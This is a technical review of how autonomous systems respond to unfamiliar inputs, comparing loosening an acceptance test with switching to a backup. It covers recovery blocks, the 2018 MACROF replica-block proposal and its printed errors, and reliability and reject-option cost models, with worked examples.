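# How Autonomous Systems Should Respond to Unknown Inputs: Weakening the Acceptance Test or Switching to a Backup

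## The two responses and the terms they rest on

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a driverless car, an autopilot or the guidance computer of a rocket. Engineers build it for conditions they can describe or gather data on, but in service it sooner or later receives an unknown input, meaning data outside what they designed, trained or tested it for. An unknown input may be harmless, dangerous or hostile. Engineers therefore add acceptance tests, which are checks of whether an input or a result is good enough to act on. When a test rejects something unfamiliar, the system can loosen the test and carry on, or it can leave the test unchanged and hand the task to a backup.

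Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's robotaxis handle a traffic light that has lost power. The driving software treats the dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver halts and then goes in turn, but it sometimes requests a confirmation check from a remote worker before it proceeds. In this example, the driving software is the primary, the component that normally does the task. The acceptance test is whatever check determines whether the software's own judgement is enough. The remote worker is a backup, which means anything that takes over from the primary.

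Engineers could also make the acceptance test less strict, so that the car crosses at junctions where it would earlier have waited for an answer. This would be a weakened test, meaning one that now passes inputs or results it would have rejected before. Waymo made a change in this direction after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 produced a backlog of requests. It began giving its cars information about outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company does not describe this as a lower threshold, and the added information may well make the check more accurate. "Weakened" refers only to what a test passes, so a weakened test can be better than the original if the things it newly passes are right.

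An acceptance test can make two kinds of error. It can pass something wrong (a false acceptance), as when the car pulls out in front of a lorry that is not going to stop, or block something right (a false rejection), as when the car stays stopped at an empty junction. Loosening the test generally reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. Switching to a backup avoids that trade-off but makes the system depend on the backup, which may be slow, or may be wrong about the same input that the primary could not handle. Engineers call the second problem a common failure.

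### The recovery block

Computer scientists worked out a general scheme for testing and switching in the 1970s. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, trace it to a 1975 paper by Brian Randell of Newcastle University, which introduced a program structure called the recovery block. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, a reprint of that paper, gives the aim as coping with errors from "residual design inadequacies", particularly in software, and not merely with hardware that occasionally malfunctions. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, sets out the procedure in detail:

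1. On entry to the block, the system secures its current state so that it can return to it. It need not copy everything. A store called a cache can record the old value of each variable just before the program first changes it.
2. The primary runs.
3. The acceptance test, an expression that comes out true or false, checks the result. A primary that divides by zero or exceeds its time limit has failed as well.
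4. If the result passes, the program ignores the remaining alternates and moves on to its next statement.
5. If the result fails, the system restores the saved state, which wipes out every effect of the failed attempt. It then runs the next alternate and applies the same test again.
6. When no alternate is left, the block reports an error. If the block sits inside a larger recovery block, the error counts as a failure there, and recovery continues at that level.

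Because the system wipes out the failed attempt, it does not have to diagnose the failure, and the next alternate receives no information about it. A log keeps the details for engineers to study later. Recovering without a diagnosis suits unknown inputs, since nobody could have written a specific remedy for them in advance. In *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design* (1978), Randell, Lee and Treleaven described the central problem as tolerating faults that designers did not or could not anticipate, and doubted that techniques for known hardware faults would work for them.

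*A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) calls the acceptance test the scheme's most crucial component, because a failure of the test is a failure of the whole block. It says tests should be simple enough to add little running time and few faults of their own.

The scheme also requires the system to be able to undo its actions. It can restore variables in memory to their old values, but it cannot unprint a cheque or undo a car's entry into a junction. Shrivastava and Akinpelu (1985), in *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks*, therefore advise programmers to keep unrecoverable operations out of the block. In a vehicle, this means testing the plan before carrying it out. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that uses vision-language models, which take in both images and text, and verifies candidate trajectories before the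 car executes them. If the system accepts none of the normal proposals, it searches for a recovery manoeuvre, in some variants with at most three calls to the model. If the search fails, the car brakes conservatively.

### A test that passes a wrong list

Melliar-Smith illustrates the recovery block with a program that sorts a list of numbers. The primary is a fast sorting routine, and two other routines stand behind it, the last of them the slow and simple bubble sort. The acceptance test checks that the list is in order and that its sum equals the sum of the original list:

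sorted(S) and sum(S) = sum(prior S)

A complete test would also check that the new list contains exactly the items of the old one. Comparing the sums takes less computation, but lists with different items can have the same sum. For example, (5, 2, 9, 4) and (2, 4, 6, 8) both sum to 20.

| Result | In order? | Sum is 20? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 5, 9) | yes | yes | correct list, passes |
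| (2, 5, 4, 9) | no | yes | wrong list, rejected |
| (2, 4, 4, 9) | yes | no (19) | wrong list, rejected |
| (2, 4, 4, 10) | yes | yes | wrong list, passes |

The last row is a false acceptance, and (5, 5, 5, 5) would also pass. How much this matters depends on which mistakes sorting routines make. A routine that loses an item or overwrites one with a copy of another will nearly always change the sum, so this quick test catches the most likely bugs but misses errors that cancel out.

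The same test can also reject correct results if the list contains decimal fractions, because computers round such numbers and the rounded sum depends on the order of addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding the list (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) from left to right gives 0.6, while adding the correctly sorted list (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) gives 0.6000000000000001. The test requires the sums to be exactly equal, so it rejects the right answer. The block then restores the list and runs the next routine, which produces the same right answer and is also rejected. After the third routine fails the test, the block reports an error. Switching routines cannot help because the fault is in the test. Allowing the two sums to differ by a billionth fixes the problem, and the only additional wrong lists the test then accepts are ordered ones whose total is off by less than that.

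Engineers find false rejections much more easily than false acceptances. A false rejection leaves an entry in the log, where someone can see that the rejected result was fine. Melliar-Smith notes that false acceptances, which leave no entry, are the harder inadequacy to locate. The logs of a system in service therefore tend to make its tests look too strict, even when the tests are also too lax.

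The usual argument for a lax acceptance test is that a strict one takes too many resources. Some engineers had suggested that a test should take about a tenth of the resources used by the calculation it checks. Melliar-Smith thought this optimistic and expected tests to take about as many resources as the calculation itself. He also regretted the drift towards merely "acceptable" results, because the quality of the tests largely determines the reliability of the system. The report supports this last claim with a set of reliability formulas.

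### Poorer alternates under one lenient test

The alternates in the sorting program all aim at the same result, but those in another program Melliar-Smith gives do not. This program adds an item to the end of a sequence, and its acceptance test checks only whether the sequence is "consistent" afterwards, that is, well formed. Suppose the sequence is (a, b, c) and the new item is d. The primary and the second routine try to produce (a, b, c, d) by different methods. If both fail, the third routine leaves (a, b, c) unchanged and warns that the new item was lost. If that fails too, the fourth discards the old sequence, keeps only (d) and issues a warning. The last routine returns an empty sequence and warns that both the sequence and the item were lost.

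All of these results pass, because an empty sequence is well formed. The program combines the two responses by switching to a backup when something fails and using a test lenient enough to accept even the worst backup's output. This may be far better than a crash for the surrounding program, which can continue with an empty sequence and a warning.

The lenient test can also let through faults in the primary. If a bug made the primary return an empty sequence, the test would pass that too, this time without a warning. Shrivastava and Akinpelu pointed out that when alternates offer degraded service, the shared test can be no stricter than the weakest alternate can pass. They propose adding a stricter check inside the primary. In the sequence program, the primary would check that the result equals the old sequence followed by the new item, and would count as failed if it did not. The lenient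 test would still apply to every result. A driverless car could likewise apply a demanding check to any plan to cross the dark junction at normal speed, and a more basic one, such as whether the path is free of obstacles, to every plan, including the one that pulls over.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

A weakened test changes what the system accepts, while a degraded mode reduces what it delivers, for example by lowering its speed, removing functions or restricting its area. Randell and colleagues describe bank terminals of the 1970s that kept taking in data while the main computer was down, which engineers called "fail-soft" operation. Such a terminal does not necessarily accept worse data. A degraded mode can even make a weakened test unnecessary. Suppose a car must always be able to stop within the distance that its sensors cover clearly, and fog has cut that distance to 10 metres.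 Under firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, and ignoring reaction time, the car needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour and less than one metre from 10. Slowing from 50 to 10 kilometres an hour therefore allows the car's plan to pass the test without any change to the test.

A backup can be a replica or an alternate. A replica is a copy of the primary with the same design. An alternate is a person or a differently designed component that can do the same task or a reduced version of it. Replicas work well against worn-out hardware because two processors of the same type rarely break at the same moment, but copies of a program share every mistake in it. *Fault-Tolerant Software for Real-Time Applications* (Hecht, 1976) concluded that backup programs must be "deliberately different" from the originals, and that error detection must be as independent as possible of the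 software it protects. This approach relies on an assumption stated in *Software Fault Tolerance* (Torres-Pomales, 2000), a NASA tutorial, that software "built differently should fail differently". If that assumption is false for a given input, the alternate offers no more protection than a replica.

A human backup differs from the software more than any second program does, but human attention is limited. A remote worker who would give the right answer about a dark junction is a poor backup if two hundred cars are waiting for answers. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify, for every condition they monitor, the signal, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. It warns that detecting an anomaly is useless if the response comes too late for safe intervention, and it lists alert overload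 as one of the ways monitoring fails.

An unknown input must also be distinguished from a sensor fault and from an attack, though all three can look alike from inside the system. A traffic light may appear dark in the camera image because the power is out, the camera is defective, or someone has covered the lamps to stop the car. A replica with its own camera solves the problem if the first camera is defective, but in a power cut both cameras accurately show a dark light, and a replica of the software will process the image in the same way. An attacker chooses the input to exploit the system's weaknesses, so loosening the acceptance test may let the attack through. Some attacks also use data that look ordinary, so a check for unfamiliar inputs will not detect them.

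In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use the standard engineering categories for such causes: interaction faults, which arise between a system and its surroundings; development faults, which its makers built in; and physical faults in its hardware. They point out that a check on a learned model can usually examine only the data. Conditions outside the intended ones are fairly easy to recognise in the data, but inputs that will trigger a mistake in the model itself are much harder, particularly when they resemble the training examples.

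An acceptance test can examine inputs or results. The recovery block tests results. Many systems with learned components also test inputs, before the primary has produced anything. Dario and colleagues, whose example is software that finds the runway in camera images during a landing, distinguish checks on whether the operating conditions are those the designers intended, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether the model's internal activity or output looks abnormal. They note that resemblance to the training data is a rough guide to correctness, because a model can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. A strict test on inputs will therefore reject cases that the primary would have handled correctly, and loosening it may do little harm. A test on results checks correctness more directly, but someone has to be able to define a wrong result. That is easy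 for a sorted list, but there may be no simple rule for a runway in a camera image, and a second method of finding the runway may fail on the same images as the first.

### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

A safe state is a condition in which a system can stay without causing harm, such as being parked at the kerb for a car. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes between halting temporarily in a safe state fixed in advance, continuing to work at reduced speed or capability (degraded operation), and aborting the task. Aborting can mean returning to the starting point or entering a safe shutdown from which the system cannot recover by itself.

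Some systems have no safe state within reach. Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) contrasts a nuclear power plant, which can rely on shutdown as a primary safety measure, with an aircraft, where shutting systems down is not always an option. An aircraft must keep moving and remain under control to stay in the air, and it cannot stop safely, as a car can at the kerb, until it has landed. Randell and colleagues put computers in aircraft and spacecraft at the extreme end of reliability requirements because they can tolerate only a momentary loss of service, nobody can repair them in flight, and wrong results are completely unacceptable.

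Cars fall in between because they can stop almost anywhere, but not everywhere they stop is safe. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that robotaxis stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that hundreds of stalled cars could block roads during an earthquake or a fire.

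A false rejection does less harm when the system has a safe state. A plant that shuts down needlessly loses a day's output, so its designers can use strict tests and make shutdown the last resort. In an aircraft, a needless rejection by the last working component can be as deadly as a wrong acceptance. The recovery block's final step, reporting an error, is not enough there because something must keep flying the aircraft. Designers therefore need either an alternate good enough to land it safely or a test loose enough to keep the primary in control.

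Evidence on the choice between the two responses comes from a 2018 design proposal, probability models, and controlled experiments with independently written programs. It also comes from benchmark tests of learned models and their detectors, simulations and vehicle trials, accident investigations in spaceflight and aviation, and the incident records of driverless car fleets.

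## The 2018 proposal to weaken for harmless surprises and replace for harmful ones

When the acceptance test fails in a recovery block, the system runs the next alternate under the same test. *Incremental Learning Through Graceful Degradations in Autonomous Systems* (Mani, Bhargava and colleagues, 2018) gave learning systems the further option of weakening the test. It proposed that the system weaken the test and work at a lower capacity after a harmless surprise, and replace the primary with a replica or alternate able to pass after a harmful one. The researchers were from Purdue University and the defence company Northrop Grumman, whose research consortium funded the work. The project's final report, *Intelligent Autonomous Systems Based on Data Analytics and Machine Learning* (Bhargava, 2018), presents the two options as a recovery block, although the original recovery block never weakens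 its test.

### The rule for choosing

The proposed workflow has five steps:

1. The system detects a data item, or a change in its surroundings, that was absent from its training and test data.
2. It analyses the item. If the environment is otherwise behaving as expected, the system lets in the new kind of data by degrees while it retrains, which the authors call progressive enhancement.
3. If the environment is not behaving as expected but the item is benign, the system weakens the test and continues with reduced functions.
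4. If the item is malignant, a replica takes over.
5. While the replica works, the system retrains the primary and tests it on the new input. When the primary returns, the replicas pass it the current state, so that it does not have to start again from the beginning.

Suppose a delivery robot trained in summer encounters snow for the first time. A check for resemblance to the training data falsely rejects its camera images, although the pavement is still passable. Switching to a replica would not help because the same test would reject the same images, so it is reasonable to loosen the test and drive slowly. Now suppose an attacker sends the robot a message that overwrites part of its memory. The test correctly rejects the message, a looser test would let the attack through, and a replica with intact memory might be able to continue. The rule makes sense in both cases if the system can distinguish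 harmless surprises from harmful ones.

Mani and colleagues give more than one criterion for switching to the replica. In their diagram and conclusion, the choice depends on whether the surprise is benign or malignant. In their introduction, the replica takes over after a "catastrophic failure" of the primary, and in their review of earlier work, it takes over when the system cannot operate with the unknown data. These criteria can conflict. An attack that quietly copies the robot's delivery addresses is malignant, but the primary still functions, so a rule based on functioning would weaken the test instead of switching to the replica. A harmless field of white snow might crash the vision program, and a rule based on harm would then leave the crashed primary in charge.

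The 2018 proposal also treats a weakened test and a degraded mode as a single step, but two examples it takes from earlier research use a degraded mode without weakening the test. In one, a car's pedestrian-detection program fails. On a motorway the car notifies the driver and carries on, while in a town it also slows down and runs the program in a degraded form. In the other, cars that follow each other closely by exchanging radio messages fall back to ordinary adaptive cruise control when messages get lost. Adaptive cruise control is an alternate, and it works because it does not need the radio.

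### Telling harmless from harmful

A rejection shows only that the item failed the test. To apply the rule, the system must also determine whether the item is harmful, although nothing in its data resembles the item. A classifier trained on known benign and malignant examples may fail on the item for the same reason that the primary does. Mani and colleagues do not specify such a classifier. They leave the handling of unknown data to future research and mention open set learning, a family of methods that let a classifier identify an item as belonging to none of its known classes. Even if such a method correctly identified the snow as new, it would not show whether the snow is dangerous.

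The system can more easily find out whether the primary can still function, because it can loosen the test and observe the result. As in a recovery block, this is safe only if the system can undo the result.

Under the proposal, idle replicas can retrain and test on new data before the primary receives it, which suggests a safer trial. A spare replica could process the unfamiliar input without controlling the wheels, and the system could check its output against other sensors. This takes time, so it is better suited to a robot that can wait than to an aircraft that cannot.

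A short trial can also miss harm that appears later. *Secure Intelligent Autonomous Systems with Cyber Attribution* (Bhargava, 2018), a proposal for the group's next project, warns of malware with a benign first phase, which a system may accept as a normal process before it runs malicious code. The trial would find this malware harmless, and the rule would then weaken the test for it. The system also needs a default for cases it cannot classify, which the 2018 paper does not provide. Weakening the test by default would let undetected attacks through, while replacing by default would make the robot switch at every snowfall to a copy that the unchanged test would also reject.

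### Spreading replicas across blocks

Most of the 2018 paper concerns a scheme for arranging replicas, called MACROF after its six parameters. A poster by the same group, Mani, Bhargava and colleagues' *Graceful Degradations in Autonomous Systems Through Combinatorial Designs*, explains the motive: an ordinary recovery block sets no limit on the number of replicas and so does not control their cost. In MACROF, a "system" is a module such as a learning model, and a block is a group of modules that can exchange data locally. The parameters are:

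- A, the number of different systems
- R, the number of systems in each block
- M, the number of blocks
- C, the number of blocks in which each system appears, and so the number of its copies
- O, the number of blocks in which any given pair of systems appears together
- F, the frequency with which primaries send updates to their replicas

Mathematicians call the arrangement a balanced incomplete block design. It is incomplete because no block contains every system, and balanced because every pair of systems appears together in the same number of blocks.

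The first five parameters depend on each other. Take one system and count its meetings with the others. There are A − 1 other systems, and it meets each of them in O blocks, so it has O(A − 1) meetings. It also sits in C blocks with R − 1 companions in each, which gives C(R − 1) meetings. The two counts must be equal, so:

C = O(A − 1)/(R − 1)

The number of blocks follows from counting all the places. A systems with C copies each fill AC places, and M blocks of size R offer MR places, so:

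M = AC/R

The paper's main example has seven systems in blocks of three, with every pair meeting once (A = 7, R = 3, O = 1). The equations give C = 6/2 = 3 and M = 21/3 = 7. The seven blocks are:

| Block | Systems |
|---|---|
| 1 | S1, S5, S7 |
| 2 | S1, S2, S6 |
| 3 | S2, S3, S7 |
| 4 | S1, S3, S4 |
| 5 | S2, S4, S5 |
| 6 | S3, S5, S6 |
| 7 | S4, S6, S7 |

S6, for example, appears with S1 and S2 in block 2, with S3 and S5 in block 6, and with S4 and S7 in block 7, so it appears with each of the other six exactly once. The poster lists block 2 as S1, S2 and S7, which must be a mistake, because S6 would then never appear with S1 or S2.

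The balance allows any two systems that need each other's data to exchange it within a block, where their copies receive the update at the same time. Mani and colleagues give the example of S6 working with both S4 and S7 in block 7. The design guarantees a shared block only for pairs. Of the 35 possible trios of the seven systems, only seven share a block.

The arrangement also protects against the loss of blocks. Each system has copies in three blocks, so it survives the loss of any two. If three blocks fail, a system is lost only if those three held all its copies, which is true of 7 of the 35 possible combinations. This helps with broken hardware or a cut cable, but not with an input that S6 mishandles by design.

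The number of copies grows quickly. If blocks hold three systems and each pair shares one block, A systems need A(A − 1)/2 copies, so 7 systems need 21 copies and 21 systems need 210. Blocks of five would reduce the 210 to 105, but Mani and colleagues advise keeping blocks small to limit complexity. They expect updates to take less effort in large installations, because engineers can use the failure rate to decide how many replicas to keep current. In their example, an installation with 700 blocks and 300 replicas has ten failures a day, so only 10 to 20 replicas may need prompt updates and the rest can be updated later in a batch. This could work for failures that engineers can predict, such as those of ageing hardware. But engineers cannot tell from past failure rates which primary the next unknown input will disable, and its replica may still be waiting for an update.

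### Errors in the printed designs

The paper lists ten further designs, all with O = 1. Seven satisfy the equations, including one with nine systems in twelve blocks that the authors write out in full. Three do not:

| Printed design | Problem | Design that satisfies the equations |
|---|---|---|
| 15 systems, 35 blocks of 3, C = 9 | C should be 14/2 = 7 | 15 systems, 35 blocks of 3, C = 7 |
| 55 systems, 55 blocks of 8, C = 8 | 54/7 is not a whole number | 57 systems, 57 blocks of 8, C = 8 |
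| 132 systems, 132 blocks of 12, C = 12 | 131/11 is not a whole number | 133 systems, 133 blocks of 12, C = 12 |

These are probably misprints, since each row is one number away from a design that exists. An example of scale in the text has a different problem. It puts 20 systems in blocks of three and estimates about 60 blocks, with each system in about 10. Since each system has to meet 19 others, two at a time, it would need 9.5 blocks. The paper states that A − 1 must be divisible by R − 1 when O is 1, which rules this design out. It illustrates the condition with eight systems in blocks of three, which fail because 7 is odd. Twenty systems fail for the same reason, since 19 is odd. The nearest perfect designs have 19 systems in 57 blocks or 21 systems in 70. The error matters little in practice because, as the paper notes, a working installation does not need perfect balance, and a few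 pairs could meet twice or not at all.

The rule for F is less clear. The 2018 proposal calls for replicas to receive updates more often when important circumstances are likely to recur. For example, if a context has more than a 50% chance of recurring within five minutes, the primary sends an update every five minutes until the probability changes. The proposal describes this as Bayesian learning, which revises a probability as data arrive. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a context C after data D as P(D|C) × P(C)/P(D). The printed formula instead divides P(D) by C, which is a context and not a number, so an engineer could not calculate the update interval from it.

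### What the experiment measured

Mani and colleagues tested the seven-system design on a modified simulator, originally built to run a program's instructions in parallel. Small storage elements, similar to the registers in a processor, stood in for autonomous modules. The team ran nine short assembly-language programs for tasks that included adding numbers, searching a list, copying data and generating Fibonacci numbers. They counted the updates needed to finish each program and bring the replicas up to date, and compared this count with that of a sequential processor without the block design.

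The sequential processor needed more updates than the block design for every program, from 1.3 times as many for a Fibonacci search to 3.1 times as many for moving data, with an average of 2.0. For these programs, the block design roughly halved the work of keeping copies current. The paper does not compare the design with a simpler parallel arrangement, such as one primary and two replicas for each task, so some or all of the gain may come from parallelism.

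The same nine ratios appear under other names in the group's later documents. Bhargava's final report calls them a "speed up" and shows a chart of clock ticks. In slides for the sponsor from the same month, Bhargava (2018) labels the chart as the number of state migrations. None of these labels refers to reliability. Updates and time may be closely related in the simulator, because the group set it to update at every tick of the operating system's clock. With that setting, the group did not test the variable interval F.

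The experiment contained no unknown inputs. The programs were ordinary routines run on ordinary data, and they had no acceptance test to weaken. The paper reports no deliberately caused failures and no count of wrong results, so its figures cannot show whether either response is better. A suitable experiment would present the system with a series of surprises, without telling it which ones the experimenters knew to be harmful. The experimenters could run the series three times, once always weakening the test, once always switching to the backup, and once following the proposed rule of weakening for harmless surprises and switching for harmful ones. They could then count the false acceptances, false rejections and interruptions in each run.

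### Replicas that inherit the primary's faults

The main objection to the proposal is that replicas share the primary's mistakes. If the primary takes a snowdrift for open pavement, its copy will too. Replacement could still help after an attack that has damaged the primary. The group's security work deals with control hijacking, in which an attacker's data overwrite the return address, the stored location where a program should continue. A replica with an intact return address can take over from a hijacked primary, but it has the same weakness, so the attacker can hijack it by sending the same data again.

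The updates can also spread corruption to the replicas. A recovery block keeps the state from before the primary ran, but a MACROF primary sends its state to the replicas as it works. Suppose it does so every five minutes, a bad input corrupts its state in minute 2, and a test detects the problem in minute 6. The replicas received the corrupted state in minute 5. With an interval of ten minutes, they would still hold the clean state from minute 0, but the system would lose six minutes of work. Mani and colleagues point out that a replica can replace a storage element whose data become corrupted, but this works only if the corruption has not already spread to the replica. Their experiment updated the replicas at every clock tick, which leaves almost no time to detect corruption before it spreads.

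Engineers could reduce this risk by updating the replicas only after the state has passed a test, and by keeping several older versions. A bad state that passed the test would still spread to the replicas, and a weakened test would let more of them through. The two responses can therefore interfere: a system that weakens its test for an input that seems harmless may corrupt its replicas before it needs them.

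As a partial reply, Mani and colleagues suggested giving each replica a different configuration and moving tasks between them from time to time. Security engineers call this moving target defence, because an attacker who has studied one configuration then faces a different one. It could stop the repeated hijacking if the attack depends on details such as where the program sits in memory. It would not help with the snowdrift, which calls for an alternate with a different model or kind of sensor. Mani and colleagues left even the varied configurations to future work and conceded that additional replicas give attackers more places to attack.

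### Later work by the group

None of the group's follow-up documents tests this choice. *Machine Learning Models to Enhance the Science of Cognitive Autonomy*, by Mani, Bhargava and colleagues, restates the two options within a general framework for autonomous systems but reports no experiment. The accompanying slides (Mani, Bhargava and colleagues, 2018) drop the distinction between benign and malignant surprises. In this version, a replica replaces any system that behaves anomalously. The system selects replicas in rotation and sends the faulty module for repair. The final report describes a demonstration in which replicas take over during attacks or anomalous conditions, but it gives no figures on how often they succeeded. Bhargava's slides from that month still list moving target defence as future work.

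The group came closest to a classifier for harm in a 2020 paper, Mani, Bhargava and colleagues' *Securing Intelligent Autonomous Systems Through Artificial Intelligence*. It builds on an earlier method for detecting anomalies in which a neural network predicts a program's next event. The actual event passes as normal if it is among the most probable few, say the top three of seven. Accepting the top four would weaken the test. The 2020 paper applies almost the same procedure as the 2018 project proposal to sequences of instructions, but labels the outcomes "benign" and "malicious" instead of "normal" and "anomalous". Everything unfamiliar therefore counts as malicious, which leaves no harmless surprises for which the 2018 rule would weaken the test. The 2020 paper reports no measurements of how accurate the labels are.

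Bhargava later led Purdue's part in a project better suited to studying unknown inputs. *DARPA Project GNOME with USC*, a page from Purdue's security research centre, CERIAS, describes a platform that generates novelty for AI systems, developed with the University of Southern California for the American defence research agency DARPA. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) explains how the platform works with the board game Monopoly. One team builds the game-playing programs and another controls the simulator, so the builders cannot prepare their programs for the changes. The 2018 experiment had no such separation. The platform tests how well programs adapt to novelty in general, and researchers could use the same arrangement to compare a program that loosens its checks when the game changes with one that hands over to a different player.

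## Probability models: what a looser acceptance test costs

The 2018 proposal did not give engineers a way to calculate when weakening the test is worth the risk. Probability models provide one by assigning a probability to each way a system can go wrong. Melliar-Smith's reliability formulas, for example, estimate how often a wrong result gets through a program built from recovery blocks, and how much this depends on the acceptance test.

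### Wrong results in nested blocks

The model describes a program in which recovery blocks contain other recovery blocks. Each alternate consists of a section of code and M inner blocks, except at the deepest level, where it is only code. The model uses two probabilities:

- f, the chance that one run of a section of code creates an error
- g, the chance that the acceptance test misses an error (a false acceptance)

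Let e be the chance that an alternate's result is wrong before the test, and E the chance that a wrong result leaves the block. An alternate can be wrong because its own code made an error or because one of its M inner blocks passed one up. Both are rare, so their chances roughly add:

e ≈ f + M × E (of an inner block)

A wrong result leaves the block only if the test misses it:

E ≈ g × e

When the nesting is deep, blocks at neighbouring levels have almost the same E. Treating them as equal gives E ≈ g(f + ME), and solving for E gives:

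E ≈ gf/(1 − gM)

This works only if gM is less than 1. Suppose that f is 0.0001 and each alternate contains three inner blocks:

| Share of errors the test misses (g) | Wrong results per million runs (E) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.2 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 300 |

Raising g from 0.01 to 0.1 makes a test ten times as likely to miss an error, but wrong results rise about fourteenfold because the inner blocks' tests are also laxer and pass more errors up. The effect is much larger at 0.3, although the figure of 300 applies only to very deep nesting; for a program with five levels it would be about 120. Once g reaches one third, each test lets through as many errors as a single inner block passed up to it, plus some from its own level, so errors accumulate from level to level.

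Even a lax test is far better than none. A program with three levels runs 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 sections of code, so without tests it would produce about 1,300 wrong results per million runs, compared with about 14 with tests at g = 0.1.

### Why the test matters more than a third alternate

The formula does not include the number of alternates. Melliar-Smith concluded that this number is insignificant as long as there are at least two, because another alternate runs only after the test has caught an error. In the example with g = 0.1, the primary is wrong about 143 times per million runs, and the test catches 129 of these errors. If the second alternate fails independently and equally rarely, the test catches errors in both only about once in 60 million runs. A third alternate could help only in those cases. It could not correct the primary's other 14 wrong results per million, because the test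 has already accepted them.

Engineers therefore gain much more from improving the test than from writing a third alternate. This is why Melliar-Smith regretted the preference for tests that check only whether a result is acceptable. He doubted that such tests could make g low enough for a system that must be highly reliable.

Melliar-Smith answered the objection that some strict tests take too long to run, using the example of a heap, a data structure that keeps its items partly sorted. Adding an item to a heap of a million takes about 20 steps, while checking the whole heap takes about a million. He proposed checking only that the routine gave the right values to the items it should change and changed nothing else. If every operation passes this check, the heap stays in order. The cache that saves old values already records which items have changed, so it could support the check with little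 extra work.

The fourteenfold increase assumes that the alternates and the tests make independent mistakes. Melliar-Smith therefore added a second rate for design errors that affect all of them alike and get through however strict the test is. If each of the 13 sections makes such an error once in a million runs, these errors add 13 wrong results per million. Raising g from 0.01 to 0.1 still adds about 13 more, but the total rises from 14 to 27, which is slightly less than double. Melliar-Smith expected shared errors to make up a high proportion of those left in thoroughly checked flight-control programs. He also called the model's input figures "purely conjectural", and intended the model for comparing designs, not for predicting how reliable a program would be.

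### The missing cost of false rejections

The formula has no term for false rejections, so engineers who used it alone to choose a test would choose one that rejects everything, since such a test misses no errors and makes E zero. Melliar-Smith expected faults in the tests to be rare, because the tests should be much simpler than the programs they check. This is plausible for a test of a sorting routine, but a test that compares camera images with training data may reject many unfamiliar scenes that the primary would handle correctly.

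The model can also include a probability r that the test rejects a correct result. Suppose r is 0.01 for unfamiliar inputs, and every alternate produces the same correct result. When the test rejects that result from one alternate, it rejects it from all of them, so adding alternates does not help. The block reports an error about 10,000 times per million runs, compared with 14 wrong results that get through. Whether a looser test is better depends on how much harm a needless rejection does compared with a wrong result.

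### Chow's rule for rejecting an input

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, had already derived a rule for when a pattern recognition system should reject an input. The classifier estimates the probability of each class and picks the most probable, but it rejects the input if that probability is below 1 − t, where t is the largest chance of error that the system tolerates in a single answer. For any given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer inputs.

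Suppose a program reading a traffic light gives red a probability of 0.90, amber 0.07 and green 0.03. If it answers "red", its chance of error is 0.10. The program rejects the image if the error threshold t is 0.05 and accepts it if t is 0.2, so raising t weakens the test.

The best value of t depends on the costs of errors and rejections. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) explains, the classifier should abstain when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. If an error costs 1,000 and a rejection costs 10, the best t is 10/1,000, or 0.01. Raising t to 0.05 with the same costs means accepting some answers with an expected cost of nearly 50 to avoid a rejection that costs 10.

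Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with t. When t rises slightly, the newly accepted inputs each have about a t chance of error, which makes them the riskiest inputs the test accepts. Suppose the primary accepts 90% of its inputs and gets 1% of those wrong, so errors make up 0.9% of all inputs. If raising t from 0.1 to 0.2 lets in another 4% of inputs, with an average error rate of 15%, they add 0.6 percentage points. Errors then rise by two thirds, while the share of inputs the primary answers rises only from 90% to 94%. The primary's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a looser test would add.

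These results require accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (Fumera and colleagues, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance when the estimates contain errors. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on remote-sensing images. Engineers could, for example, be stricter with a class about which the program is usually overconfident. But an unknown input may belong to none of the classes. A program whose only classes are red, amber and green has to divide its probability among them even when the lamp is dark. If it gives red 0.995, the estimated chance of error is 0.005, so the input passes a threshold of 0.01.

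### Comparing the costs of weakening, switching and stopping

Chow's rule charges a fixed cost for a rejection, whatever happens to the input afterwards. If the system hands the rejected input to a backup, the backup may be wrong too. A simple comparison of the two responses needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that the primary is wrong on an input that only the weakened test passes
- q, the chance that the backup is wrong on that input
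- H, the harm of an error
- c, the cost of switching, such as a delay or a remote worker's time

On average, weakening the test costs pH and switching costs c + qH. The system should therefore weaken the test if:

pH < c + qH

Suppose that p is 0.02, H is 1,000, c is 10 and q is 0.005. Weakening the test has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, while switching has an expected loss of 10 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 15, so the system should switch. If the backup's error rate, q, rises by one percentage point to 0.015, the expected loss from switching becomes 10 + 15 = 25, and the system should weaken the test instead.

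Equivalently, the system should weaken the test if p − q < c/H, meaning that the backup's advantage in accuracy is smaller than the cost of switching divided by the harm of an error. In the example, this limit is 0.01. If an error could kill someone and H were a million, the limit would be 0.00001, and the system should nearly always use whichever component is less likely to be wrong.

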